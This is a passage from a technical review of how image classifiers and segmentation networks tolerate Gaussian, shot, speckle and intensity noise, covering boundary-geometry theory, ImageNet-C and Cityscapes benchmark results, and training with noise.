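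The noise must also cover many pixels. If it all falls on one pixel, the result depends on a single weight, which may be large or nearly zero. For noise spread evenly over k values, one bound on the probability of a large deviation includes the term 2·e^(−k/200). At k = 100 this term exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, but at k = 1,000 the term is only 0.013.

Shot noise in an ordinary photograph easily meets this condition. For random weights and a picture with CIFAR-10's average brightness and contrast, the score variance differs from one set of weights to another by only about 1.4% (one standard deviation), compared with 46% for the four-pixel image. The condition is harder to meet for white digits on a black background, because the noise is confined to the strokes.

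Training does not produce random weights, however. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) argue that some pixels matter more to a model's decision than others, so adding equal noise to every pixel may not be the best choice. They study randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. This method can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size will change the result.

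One study used three methods to choose the mean and variance of the noise separately for each pixel, two of them with a neural network. The share of images with a guaranteed correct label rose by up to 182.6% at large perturbation sizes. This supports the idea that placement can matter when the noise is fitted to the task. It is weaker evidence about shot noise, which follows brightness whether or not the model relies on bright pixels. The gain also includes the effect of changing the noise means.

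### From flat boundaries to deep networks

A deep network has no single list of weights, so Franceschi and colleagues replace w with the gradient of the score at the nearest point on the boundary. This gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. They also assume that the boundary is locally approximately flat, meaning that within a certain radius of the image it lies between two parallel planes at distances of (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r from the image. If γ is zero, the boundary is perfectly flat within that radius.

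Under this assumption, the lower bound from the linear case is multiplied by 1 − γ and the upper bound by 1 + γ. Their constants also loosen slightly, to 0.44 and 2.4 at ε = 0.15. With 1,000 labels instead of two, the formal lower bound drops further, because noise can push the image across any of 999 boundaries. But Franceschi and colleagues found that the two-label constant still gave a valid lower bound in their experiments.

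The word "locally" is misleading here, because the flat region must extend at least as far as the noise does. That distance is about √d times r, the shortest distance to the boundary, which makes it several hundred times r for a full-size image. They add that the condition only has to hold with high probability, so a few sharply curved directions don't matter if random noise seldom points along them.

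Several measurements support this weaker condition. Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices through the boundaries of three networks and found very little curvature, except where the boundaries of different labels met. Ford and colleagues found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused an error, then searched for the nearest error to each clean image. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction of 2.33σ. The largest departure came from a network trained on worst-case perturbations (adversarial training), whose boundary was farther away than predicted.

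Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundary curvature directly in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The boundary curved much more along directions that led to nearby errors than along random directions. Adversarial training flattened the boundary. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, likewise describes slices near some images in which the boundary is highly curved, but notes that in most random slices the boundary is far from the image.

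These results suggest that the flat model is reasonable for weak random noise, but they do not directly test brightness-dependent noise, which is stronger in some directions than in others.

### The test on VGG-19

Franceschi and colleagues made that test with VGG-19 and 30,000 ImageNet validation images. They added Gaussian noise only to pixels whose brightness (the sum of red, green and blue) exceeded a threshold, with variance proportional to brightness. They scaled the total variance to 1 in every image, so the noise was confined to a few places in a picture with few white pixels and spread almost everywhere in a mostly white one. This pattern is more extreme than benchmark shot noise, which affects every pixel that isn't black.

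For each image, they increased the noise until the network changed its label in 15% of draws, then divided the noise size by the estimated distance to the boundary. If the gradient points in a typical direction, the theorem predicts that this ratio will be between ½√d and 2√d, however many pixels are white. These limits are the linear constants, 0.51 and 1.74, rounded outwards.

The results mostly fitted the prediction, but for images with many white pixels, the network tolerated more noise than the theorem's upper limit. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are related to the gradient and the assumption of a random direction fails.

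Suppose a white background fills 80% of a picture but accounts for only 20% of the squared gradient, because the network relies mainly on the object. Noise confined to the background would have to be √(0.8/0.2) = 2 times as large as evenly spread noise to cause the same error rate. That would bring the ratio to about 1.9√d, near the upper limit.

The explanation works less well for pictures that are almost entirely white. The noise in these pictures is nearly the same at every pixel, so the theorem gives a ratio close to √d whatever the gradient. A high ratio in such a picture would need another cause. The boundary may curve away from the image, or clipping may remove part of the noise, though Franceschi and colleagues do not say whether they clipped the noisy images. The classifier might also be unusually robust to every kind of random noise on white pictures. Adding evenly spread noise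 to the same images would help separate these possibilities, but the paper includes no such comparison.

The predicted range is also wide, with an upper limit four times its lower limit, or 16 times in noise power. The power of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise rises by a factor of about 23 from level 1 to level 5, so the range spans most of the benchmark's scale. Placement could change the tolerable noise power severalfold without taking an image outside the predicted range. The published plot also averages images with the same amount of white, which hides differences between them. The test therefore supports √d as a rough guide but cannot rule out a moderate effect of placement.

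### Where benchmark noise departs from the theorem

The theorem is least reliable for strong noise, because a boundary that is flat near the original image may not be flat farther away. Based on the pixel variance of CIFAR-10, two unrelated pictures in the dataset differ by about 0.36 per colour value (root-mean-square). Gaussian noise at full-size level 5 has a σ of 0.38 before clipping. If ImageNet pictures have similar contrast, this noise moves an image about as far as replacing it with a different photograph would.

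Gaussian noise is equally likely to raise or lower the score, so a single flat boundary can cause errors at most half the time on an image that the classifier labels correctly without noise. ResNet-50 mislabels about 71% of images with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five ImageNet-C levels, so multiple boundaries, curvature or a shift in brightness must contribute. The theorem covers only error probabilities below one-third for linear classifiers and one-sixth for networks.

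Curvature in the score can also make placement matter. To a second approximation, noise shifts the average score by ½(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …), where h₁, h₂ and so on measure how the score curves along each pixel. If the curvature differs between bright and dark pixels, shot noise and Gaussian noise of equal power produce different shifts. The shift grows in proportion to the noise variance, σ², while the random scatter in the linear score grows in proportion to σ. From level 1 to level 5, the scatter increases about 5 times and the shift about 23 times.

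Clipping breaks a different assumption, that the noise has a mean of zero. When a classifier averages 1,000 white values under shot noise at full-size level 5, the random errors largely cancel and leave a scatter of about 0.009. Clipping lowers the average by 0.22, more than 20 times the scatter. This shift does not affect a classifier that subtracts one white pixel from another, because both pixels darken equally on average. The proof in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* needs an extra assumption about the distance to the boundary to cover noise with a non-zero mean.

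Finally, the theorem compares noises of equal total variance, but the noises in benchmarks are not matched this way. This departure from the theorem is the easiest to correct, because the peak count and brightness of the images are known.

### What the theorem predicts for shot noise

Where the flat model holds and clipping is negligible, shot noise with peak count c should cause as many errors as Gaussian noise with

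σ = √(B/c),

where B is again the average brightness weighted by the squared gradient. If the gradient has no relation to brightness, B is simply the mean brightness of the picture, and only the difference in noise power matters. The theorem then predicts that shot noise will be somewhat harder than Gaussian noise at the same level of ImageNet-C and easier in CIFAR-10-C, even though its dependence on brightness has no effect of its own.

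If the placement of noise matters, B would differ from the mean brightness. B cannot exceed 1, the brightness of a white pixel, so in a picture with ImageNet's mean brightness of 0.449, shot noise can act like Gaussian noise of at most 2.2 times its power. It reaches that maximum only if the network relies entirely on white pixels. There is no such limit in the other direction, because a network that relies only on black pixels would be unaffected by shot noise of any strength.

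The theorem does not predict B or accuracy for a trained network. An experimenter could estimate B by calculating the gradient for each test image and averaging brightness weighted by the squared gradient. Accuracy also depends on how far each image lies from the boundary, so two networks with the same B can have very different error rates, even though shot noise and Gaussian noise of equal power are equally difficult for each network.

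## What tests of trained models show

Shot noise has slightly more power than Gaussian noise at every ImageNet-C level. If only power mattered, networks should make slightly more errors under shot noise, and most of the networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested did. ResNet-18's average error rate over the five levels was 77.1% under Gaussian noise and 78.7% under shot noise, giving Corruption Errors (errors as a percentage of AlexNet's) of 87 and 88. VGG-19 mislabelled 78.9% of images under Gaussian noise and 81.4% under shot noise. With batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, its error rates were 72.7% and 74.2%.

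### Strong and faint noise on ImageNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, a benchmark of much fainter disturbances. Each of its noise sequences starts with a clean image and continues with about 30 or more noisy copies, each made by adding new noise to the clean image. A network's score is the share of copies it labels differently from the clean image, whether or not its label for the clean image was right.

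The table combines the two benchmarks. The middle columns show how many percentage points ImageNet-C noise added to each network's error rate. Rounding in the published scores makes these figures uncertain by about 0.4 points. The last two columns show the share of faintly noisy copies to which the network gave a new label.

| Network | Clean error | Added by Gaussian | Added by shot | New label, faint Gaussian | New label, faint shot |
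|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 45.1 | 45.9 | 23.7% | 30.1% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 53.0 | 53.0 | 34.8% | 42.1% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 55.0 | 55.8 | 21.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 46.9 | 48.5 | 17.5% | 21.9% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 51.3 | 53.8 | 17.7% | 22.8% |
| VGG-19, batch normalisation | 25.8% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 15.8% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 47.0 | 49.4 | 14.0% | 17.4% |

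From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell by almost half, but strong noise still added about as many errors as before. Newer networks did better on noisy images mainly because they made fewer errors on clean ones. They did handle faint noise better, although ResNet-50 still changed its label on about one in six or seven of the noisy copies.

Shot noise has about 18% more power than Gaussian noise, averaged over the five levels, which can explain the small gaps between the middle columns. Gaussian power grows about 23-fold from level 1 to level 5. If a network's error rises by 50 points over that range, in proportion to the logarithm of the power, 18% more power should add about 2.7 points. The four networks that are most accurate on noisy images show gaps of 1.5 to 2.5 points. The other three already mislabel more than 85% of noisy images, which leaves little room for a gap.

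AlexNet's average error was 84.5% under speckle, 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 89.4% under shot noise. If ImageNet pictures have about the same contrast as those in CIFAR-10, speckle has roughly 19% less power than Gaussian noise, so the errors increase in the same order as the noise power.

Faint noise is a better test of whether networks differ in their sensitivity to bright pixels, because the flat-boundary theory is most reliable when noise is faint. A network that relied unusually heavily on bright pixels should change its label much more often under shot noise than under Gaussian noise. But the ratio between the two rates was similar for all seven networks, from 1.21 for SqueezeNet to 1.29 for VGG-19, which suggests that they share much the same relative sensitivity. The size of the ratio is weak evidence of how much they depend on brightness unless the strengths of the two faint noises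 are known.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Multigrid networks, which process an image at several resolutions in every layer, clearly outperformed ResNets on noisy images. They suggest that access to coarse structure helps a network suppress noise in individual pixels. They also tried removing noise before classification with non-local means, a standard noise-removal method, and adjusted its strength to the estimated noise in each image. This raised ResNet-50's mean Corruption Error over all 15 corruptions from 76.7 to 82.1. They think this probably happened because the method also removed fine detail from images that contained no noise.

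### Newer models and a wider range of noise

The networks in the table date from 2012 to the mid-2010s. *SwordBench* uses three more recent models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. All three turn an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other programs can use for many tasks. The benchmark leaves these models unchanged and trains a classifier of one or two layers on their output.

In the CLIP result described earlier, Gaussian noise caused visible damage one severity level before shot noise, the reverse of the order in the older networks. Because this set-up measures the accuracy of CLIP and the added classifier together, either could be responsible for the reversal. One threshold for one model is also weaker evidence than average errors for seven networks.

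To test steering on artificial corruptions, the benchmark pairs each clean picture with a corrupted copy. A method then looks for a direction v in the representation h that separates the two groups, and the benchmark subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h − (v·h)v.

The same procedure could help compare shot noise and Gaussian noise. If their directions nearly coincided, the model would represent both in much the same way, and removing one direction should reduce the effect of both.

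Cohen and Gilmore instead changed the network itself. They added a fixed rule that adjusts each unit's output according to the activity around it. The rule is modelled on Conway's Game of Life, a grid simulation where a cell lives or dies depending on its neighbours. They report substantially higher accuracy under pixel noise, with some loss of accuracy on clean images.

The standard severity scale for small images ends at a noise level low enough that a network can score well on it and still fail when the noise is slightly stronger. One study added four levels that continue to pure noise. At each level, it reports accuracy averaged over Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. This average suits the study's comparison of networks, but it can hide whether a change to a network helps more with one type of noise than another.

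Their network might well show such a difference on handwritten digits. Cohen and Gilmore found that the rule made the network's decisions depend more on the object and less on the background, although the effect varied with the type of network. Shot noise leaves MNIST's black background clean, so this shift should help more against Gaussian noise than against shot noise. Scoring the network separately on each noise would test this prediction.

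### A segmentation test with stronger noise in dark areas

The most detailed comparison of noise types comes from image segmentation. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, trained networks on clean pictures and tested them with 19 corruptions. They used ImageNet-C's Gaussian, shot, speckle and impulse noise, and added a noise of their own that is stronger in dark areas, like the noise they had observed in real cameras.

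Their formula for this intensity noise turns a clean colour value Φ, between 0 and 1, into

log₂(2^Φ + w·(L + C)).

L is a random draw that all three colour values of a pixel share, so it makes the pixel lighter or darker. C is a separate draw for each colour and produces coloured specks. Both follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and w sets the strength.

The effect of brightness follows in three steps if the noise is small:

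1. L and C are independent, so their sum has a standard deviation of √2. Multiplying by w gives √2·w.
2. The noise acts on 2^Φ, which is 1 at black and 2 at white. At that point, the logarithm has a slope of 1/(2^Φ·ln 2).
3. The product of the two is the standard deviation of the final noise, about **2.04·w·2^(−Φ)**.

The standard deviation of the noise is 2.04w at black, 1.44w at mid-grey and 1.02w at white, so black pixels receive noise with twice the standard deviation of white ones, or four times the variance. Benchmark shot noise instead increases with brightness.

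Noise in a real camera follows this pattern only roughly. In the earlier calculation for a sensor with read noise, display noise at 1% of white's light was 1.3 to 1.6 times as strong as at white, depending on the tone curve. The formula gives about 1.8 times at the same display value. It also makes mid-grey noticeably noisier than white, while the camera calculation gives only a small difference. Kamann and Rother describe the noise as added in linear colour space, but 2^Φ is not proportional to light, since it equals 1 rather than 0 at black.

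Intensity noise also differs in colour from the benchmark noises. Because L and C have equal variance, the noise in any two colour values of a pixel has a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the three values therefore leaves twice the variance that independent noise of the same power would leave. This alone could make intensity noise harder for a network that relies mainly on light and dark.

### How strong the noises were

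Kamann and Rother measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the corrupted pictures to make the severity levels comparable. The table gives their averages for the Cityscapes street scenes. A higher number means weaker noise.

| Noise | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 13.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Shot | 14.2 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Speckle | 17.0 | 14.5 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
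| Intensity | 20.5 | 18.6 | 14.4 | 10.8 | 7.1 |

The table gives no unit for the signal-to-noise ratios, but the steps between them fit decibels. Raising the Gaussian σ from 0.08 to 0.12 should lower the ratio by 3.5 dB, and the listed values fall by 3.3. The ratio may be the root-mean-square signal divided by the root-mean-square noise. Level 1 speckle has a standard deviation of 15% of each pixel's value, so this definition gives 1/0.15, or 16.5 dB, close to the 17.0 in the table. Clipping can account for the small excess.

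The figures also support the earlier calculation that shot noise is relatively weaker in dark datasets. For pictures as bright as ImageNet's, the formulas give a signal-to-noise ratio 0.2 to 1.2 dB lower for shot noise than for Gaussian noise, depending on the level. The measured ratio was 0.1 to 0.9 dB lower on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs, and 0.5 to 1.4 dB lower on ADE20K, a set of varied scenes with 150 categories. On Cityscapes, shot noise had the higher ratio at four of the five levels. The 1.0 dB difference at level 1 implies that Cityscapes pictures have a mean brightness of about 0.3.

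On Cityscapes, the ratios are almost equal, between 9.8 and 10.8, for Gaussian and shot noise at level 2, speckle noise at level 3 and intensity noise at level 4. Scores at these settings would allow a fairly direct comparison, but the published curves for individual levels show speckle noise on Cityscapes, shot noise on PASCAL VOC and intensity noise on ADE20K, each with a different network, and none shows Gaussian noise. The comparison therefore has to use scores averaged over levels 1 to 3. Kamann and Rother limited their noise averages to these levels because the damage was so severe.

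### Scores on street scenes

The scores below again measure the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100. For each category, the overlap is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. The first six rows are versions of the segmentation system DeepLabv3+, each with a different backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the picture). The last row shows the average signal-to-noise ratio over the same three levels.

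| Network | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Speckle | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 16.6 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 13.2 | 16.3 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Xception-41 | 77.8 | 17.0 | 21.6 | 43.7 | 48.6 |
| Xception-65 | 78.4 | 15.0 | 19.8 | 42.4 | 46.5 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 14.9 | 19.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| ICNet | 65.9 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 27.9 | 29.7 |
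| FCN8s | 66.7 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 |
| DilatedNet | 68.6 | 15.6 | 18.4 | 32.7 | 35.4 |
| ResNet-38 | 77.5 | 13.7 | 18.2 | 38.3 | 35.9 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 11.0 | 15.4 | 34.2 | 32.4 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 24.7 | 29.7 |
| *Average SNR (dB)* | – | 10.0 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 17.8 |

Every network lost most of its score under Gaussian and shot noise, but Xception-71 still averaged 60.4 over all five levels of Gaussian blur.

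All 12 networks scored higher under shot noise than under Gaussian noise, and higher still under speckle. But the noises that did less damage were also weaker, so the scores alone don't show that shot noise and speckle are easier because they are signal-dependent. For Xception-71, the score was 26.3 points higher under speckle than under Gaussian noise and the signal-to-noise ratio was 3.8 dB higher, or about 7 points per decibel. At that rate, the 0.7 dB advantage of shot noise over Gaussian noise would raise the score by about 5 points, close to the actual difference of 4.5.

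This agreement does not prove that noise strength explains everything. Shot noise alters dark pixels little and speckle noise alters them even less, so a network that relied on dark areas would produce the same order of scores. On Cityscapes, the two explanations predict similar scores.

Intensity noise was 3.5 to 4.6 dB weaker than speckle at each of the three levels, yet ResNet-50, FCN8s, ResNet-38 and PSPNet all scored lower under it. The difference was only 0.2 points for ResNet-50 but 6.1 points for FCN8s. Noise strength therefore cannot explain the lower scores.

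One possible reason is how the noise is distributed over dark and bright areas. If Cityscapes images have the brightness and contrast implied by the signal-to-noise ratios, a dark pixel with a value of 0.1 receives more than six times as much variance from intensity noise as from speckle, even though intensity noise has only about 40% of the total power. Street scenes contain large dark regions, and a segmentation model has to label every pixel in them.

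The shared colour component is another possible reason for FCN8s's result, but it seems too small to explain the result alone. For a network that used only the average of the three colour values, it would cancel 3 dB of the advantage, but intensity noise would still be about 1 dB weaker on average. Testing intensity noise with independent colours would separate the two effects.

### Scores on brighter pictures

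Gaussian noise, shot noise and speckle are closer in strength on PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, so these datasets provide a fairer comparison. The table again shows averages over levels 1 to 3.

| Dataset and backbone | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Speckle | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50 | 69.6 | 43.2 | 44.2 | 50.9 | 59.8 |
| PASCAL VOC, Xception-71 | 76.7 | 56.6 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 69.9 |
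| *Average SNR (dB)* | – | 15.5 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 23.1 |
| ADE20K, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 19.4 | 28.5 |
| ADE20K, Xception-71 | 42.4 | 24.0 | 23.3 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| *Average SNR (dB)* | – | 15.2 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 22.8 |

On PASCAL VOC, shot noise was slightly stronger than Gaussian noise but lowered scores slightly less. All five backbones scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher under shot noise. Kamann and Rother also tested five modified versions of each backbone, and 27 of the 30 networks, including the originals, scored higher under shot noise. The result does not depend on a single network, though the 30 tests are not independent because the networks share training and test pictures.

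A rough estimate of shot noise's advantage at equal strength assumes that the score falls linearly as the signal-to-noise ratio decreases. Xception-71 should not score higher with level 1 Gaussian noise than on clean pictures, so each decibel of noise lowers its score by at most about 6.5 points. Shot noise was 0.4 dB stronger, which could have lowered the score by up to 2.8 points. At equal strength, its advantage would therefore be between 1 and about 4 points, compared with a total loss of 20 points from Gaussian noise.

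Speckle shows a larger advantage. It was 0.9 dB weaker than Gaussian noise, which should raise Xception-71's score by at most 5.8 points, but the score was 6.6 points higher. For the other four backbones, the advantage was close to this limit or above it. The 0.9 dB difference probably raises scores by much less than the limit, because level 1 noise surely did some damage. Speckle therefore appears less harmful than Gaussian noise of the same strength on these pictures.

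The difference could come from which parts of a picture each noise affects, or from how the noise's strength relative to the signal varies between pictures. Under Gaussian noise, dark pictures have the lowest signal-to-noise ratios, while speckle keeps the ratio almost constant across pictures. If the darkest pictures account for much of the lost accuracy under Gaussian noise, models would score better under speckle even if the noise's location within a picture didn't matter. Matching the power of the two noises separately for each picture would separate these explanations.

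On ADE20K, networks did not generally score higher under shot noise than under Gaussian noise. All 18 networks with Xception backbones scored lower under shot noise, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Of the 18 with ResNet or MobileNet backbones, 17 scored higher, by at most 0.5 points. The shot noise was 0.7 dB stronger, which may explain the Xception results. The consistent split between backbones suggests that a network's design can affect its relative sensitivity to the two noises, though only by about a point.

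### When model rankings change

The choice between Gaussian and shot noise hardly affects which networks look most robust. On Cityscapes, the rank correlation between the table's scores under Gaussian noise and under shot noise is 0.97, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The rank correlation between clean scores and scores under Gaussian noise is 0.10. GSCNN came first on clean pictures and last under Gaussian noise, while DilatedNet rose from tenth to second.

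Intensity noise changes the order of the networks more, and the rank correlation between its results and those for Gaussian noise is 0.82. Xception-71 moved from fourth place to first, DilatedNet fell from second to sixth, and FCN8s fell from ninth to last. Testing with intensity noise could therefore change which network a designer chooses for dark scenes.

Changes to one network show whether such reversals come from the type of noise or its strength. Kamann and Rother removed the atrous convolutions from Xception-71, which are filters that skip neighbouring positions and so cover a wider area. The score fell by 7.2 points under Gaussian noise, 8.2 under shot noise, 8.4 under speckle noise and 7.0 under intensity noise, so the filters helped about equally against all four. Replacing another module with one that an automated search had selected for clean pictures also lowered all four scores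 by about 8 points, although it slightly raised the clean score.

The atrous spatial pyramid pooling module examines features at several scales at once. When it was removed without a replacement, Xception-71 scored 3.6 points higher under Gaussian noise and 2.9 points higher under shot noise, but 1.4 points lower under speckle and 5.5 points lower under intensity noise. Noise strength is a simpler explanation for these differences than noise type, because the effect also reversed as speckle alone grew stronger. The network without the module scored lower on clean pictures but did best of all the versions from speckle level 3 upwards.

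One result for ResNet-101 seems to depend on the type of noise. Its long-range link passes early, detailed features directly to the final stage. Removing the link lowered the score by 3.4 points under speckle noise and by 9.6 under intensity noise, although the original scores were similar, at 36.9 and 39.9. The effect is not general, because removing the same link from Xception-41 improved its scores under all four types of noise.

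### Comparisons with people

A large loss of accuracy is a sign of fragility only if the picture still contains enough information to recognise the object. ResNet-50 mislabels about 71% of images under Gaussian noise, but this average includes level 5, where a person may also fail to identify many objects. The changed labels in ImageNet-P are easier to interpret because the noise is faint, but some changes may be between closely related categories or on images the network was unsure about even without noise.

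Hendrycks and Dietterich call the classifiers in their study "decidedly subhuman", but they did not test people on ImageNet-C. They cite a 2017 experiment by Dodge and Karam, which compared people and networks on pictures with Gaussian noise or blur. People recognised the distorted pictures better than the networks did, even when the networks were trained further on the same kinds of distortion. Lack of exposure to such pictures therefore does not fully explain the gap.

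Geirhos and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2017 with noisy and elastically deformed pictures. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, people and networks differed in the pattern of their mistakes. Two observers can have the same overall accuracy and still fail on different pictures, so a match in accuracy at one noise level would not show that a network recognises objects the way people do. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to changes in colour, noise, blur and rotation, and the results partly prompted Kamann and Rother's question about network design. The 152-layer ResNet tolerated noise better than the older GoogLeNet, but the two networks differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which feature helped.

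A later study by Geirhos and colleagues may explain the gap between people and networks. As Kamann and Rother summarise it, networks trained on ImageNet rely more on local texture, while people rely more on an object's overall shape. Pixel noise hides fine texture but leaves large outlines visible, so it should impair recognition more in networks than in people. Kamann and Rother saw a similar pattern in segmentation, where noise, snow, frost and heavy compression often did more damage than blur or changes in brightness.

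The texture explanation applies to both Gaussian and shot noise. Before clipping, the two have the same expected balance of coarse and fine patterns at equal power, so neither should hide more texture over a whole picture. Within a picture, shot noise hides more texture than Gaussian noise in bright areas and less in dark ones. Dodge and Karam's result concerns Gaussian noise. It supports the claim that networks tolerate such noise less well than people do, but it cannot show whether the gap would be wider or narrower under shot noise.

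## What training with noise shows

A network may fail on a noisy picture because the noise has destroyed the information that distinguishes one object from another, or because the network cannot use information that is still there. Training on noisy pictures helps to separate these explanations. If a network of the same design labels many more new noisy pictures correctly after such training, those pictures must have contained the necessary information, because only the network has changed.

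A network's failure after training is harder to interpret than success, because the noise may have destroyed the information needed for recognition or the training may have been unsuitable. Accuracy after training is therefore a lower limit on what a network could achieve with the noisy pictures.

### Fine-tuning ResNet-50

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues aimed to build more robust networks, but their results also serve as a test of this kind. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet pictures, which means they continued its training at a low learning rate. Half of the pictures in each batch received fixed-variance Gaussian noise, and the other half stayed clean to preserve accuracy on ordinary pictures. Fine-tuning for 30 to 90 passes through the training pictures gave better results than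 training from scratch for 120 passes.

Rusak and colleagues tuned the noise strength by training some networks with a single σ and others with a σ drawn at random for each picture from a set of values. On ImageNet-C, the best single value was about 0.5, stronger than the benchmark's level 5. They kept two networks, one trained at σ = 0.5 and one trained on the five strengths of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, from 0.08 to 0.38. Choosing these networks by their ImageNet-C scores inflates those scores, but with so few candidates the effect should be small beside gains of about 30 points.

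Earlier attempts at noise training had produced little or no general improvement. Rusak and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of σ. In their view, very strong noise makes a network specialise in that noise, while pictures with very weak noise hardly differ from clean ones.

ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise, so a network trained on that noise is partly tested on the same corruption. Rusak and colleagues therefore fine-tuned another network on speckle, which is not one of the benchmark's 15 scored corruptions. The table combines their main results with figures from the *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*. All values are the percentage of images labelled correctly, averaged over the five severity levels.

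| Noise in training | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Other 12 corruptions | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 29 | 27 | 24 | 42.3 | 39.2 |
| Speckle | 75.8 | 55 | 58 | 49 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| Gaussian, five strengths | 76.1 | 67 | 65 | 64 | 45.2 | 49.2 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 58 | 59 | 57 | 47.1 | 49.4 |

Shot noise lowered the original network's accuracy by 49 points. After the network was trained on the five strengths of Gaussian noise, the loss was only 11 points, and accuracy on clean pictures had not changed. About three-quarters of the original loss therefore came from the network's failure to use information that was still in the pictures. The remaining 11 points could reflect lost information, imperfect training or both.

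The averages also imply a minimum accuracy at level 5, the strongest noise. If the network had labelled levels 1 to 4 as accurately as clean pictures, it would still have needed about 20% at level 5 to average 65%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would give 0.1%. The true figure at level 5 is probably well above 20%, because accuracy must have started to fall at lower levels.

Two experiments on another network, InceptionV3, show why poor results after training are weak evidence of lost information. Ford and colleagues trained it from scratch, with noise on every picture and σ drawn evenly between 0 and 0.4. Its accuracy under shot noise rose from 34.3% to 38.8%. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an existing InceptionV3 at σ = 0.4 with half of the pictures clean, and accuracy rose from 40.3% to 59.6%. Without this second result, the 38.8% could have been mistaken for a sign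 that shot noise had destroyed most of the useful information. The two procedures differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most.

RAW-Bench, from 2025, points the same way for segmentation, where training on the same noise recovered most of the lost score.

### Transfer from one variance function to another

None of these ResNet-50 networks was trained on shot noise, so their shot-noise scores measure how well training on one variance function transfers to another. The network trained on the five Gaussian strengths had no brightness-dependent noise in its training data, but it scored 65% under shot noise, 2 points below its score under Gaussian noise. The original network had about the same gap.

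Training on speckle also improved accuracy under shot and Gaussian noise, but it reversed their order. The speckle-trained network scored 58% under shot noise and 55% under Gaussian noise, although shot noise has more power at every level. A likely reason is that speckle gave the network little practice with noisy shadows, which are more common under Gaussian noise than under shot noise. The variance function used in training therefore seems to change accuracy by only a few points, while speckle training as a whole raised it by 26 to 31 points.

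The lower scores after speckle training do not show that signal-dependent noise is less effective for training. The speckle network trained for only 10 passes because it converged sooner, and Rusak and colleagues did not match the power of its training noise to that of the Gaussian noise. A fairer comparison would train separate networks on shot noise and Gaussian noise of equal power, then test each network on both.

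Transfer makes sense if the networks learned to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Errors at different pixels are independent in all these noises, so averaging over a small area reduces them whatever the variance function is. The results for impulse noise support this explanation. Although impulse noise looks very different from Gaussian noise, accuracy under it rose from 24% to 64% after training on the five strengths of Gaussian noise.

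Noise training also improved accuracy on some pictures without added noise. Training at σ = 0.5 raised accuracy from 39% to 47% under out-of-focus blur and from 45% to 55% on coarsely pixelated pictures. Accuracy stayed at 39% under reduced contrast and fell from 46% to 44% under fog. Strong noise hides fine detail, so the network may have learned to rely more on large shapes, which would help when blur or pixelation removes that detail. The network trained on the five weaker noise strengths did better on noisy pictures but gained less on the other corruptions.

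Training on worst-case perturbations did not work as a replacement for training on random noise. A ResNet-50 with conventional adversarial training scored 19.1% under shot noise, about 8 points below the ordinary network, and labelled only 60.5% of clean pictures correctly.

On MNIST-C, training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy over all 15 corruptions from 86.9% to 92.4%. Accuracy under shot noise rose only from 98% to 99%, so it added almost nothing to this gain. The largest improvement was under fog, from 50% to 91%, although the same kind of training did not help with fog on ImageNet-C.

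### Noise that a second network learns to make

Rusak and colleagues then asked which random noise would do the most damage. They trained a small network, the generator, to turn random Gaussian numbers into noise that made ResNet-50 fail. The generator applied the same rule to each pixel separately, so it could not link the noise in neighbouring pixels. It did not receive the picture as input, so it could not adjust the noise to the picture's brightness. A fixed limit on the total size of the noise kept it from succeeding just by making the noise stronger.

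To compare types of noise, they increased each one until the network mislabelled the picture, then took the median noise level at which this happened across the test pictures. The table gives their results as the root-mean-square change per colour value, assuming pictures 224 pixels wide and high. A larger value means the network tolerated stronger noise.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Learned noise |
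|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.10 | 0.04 |
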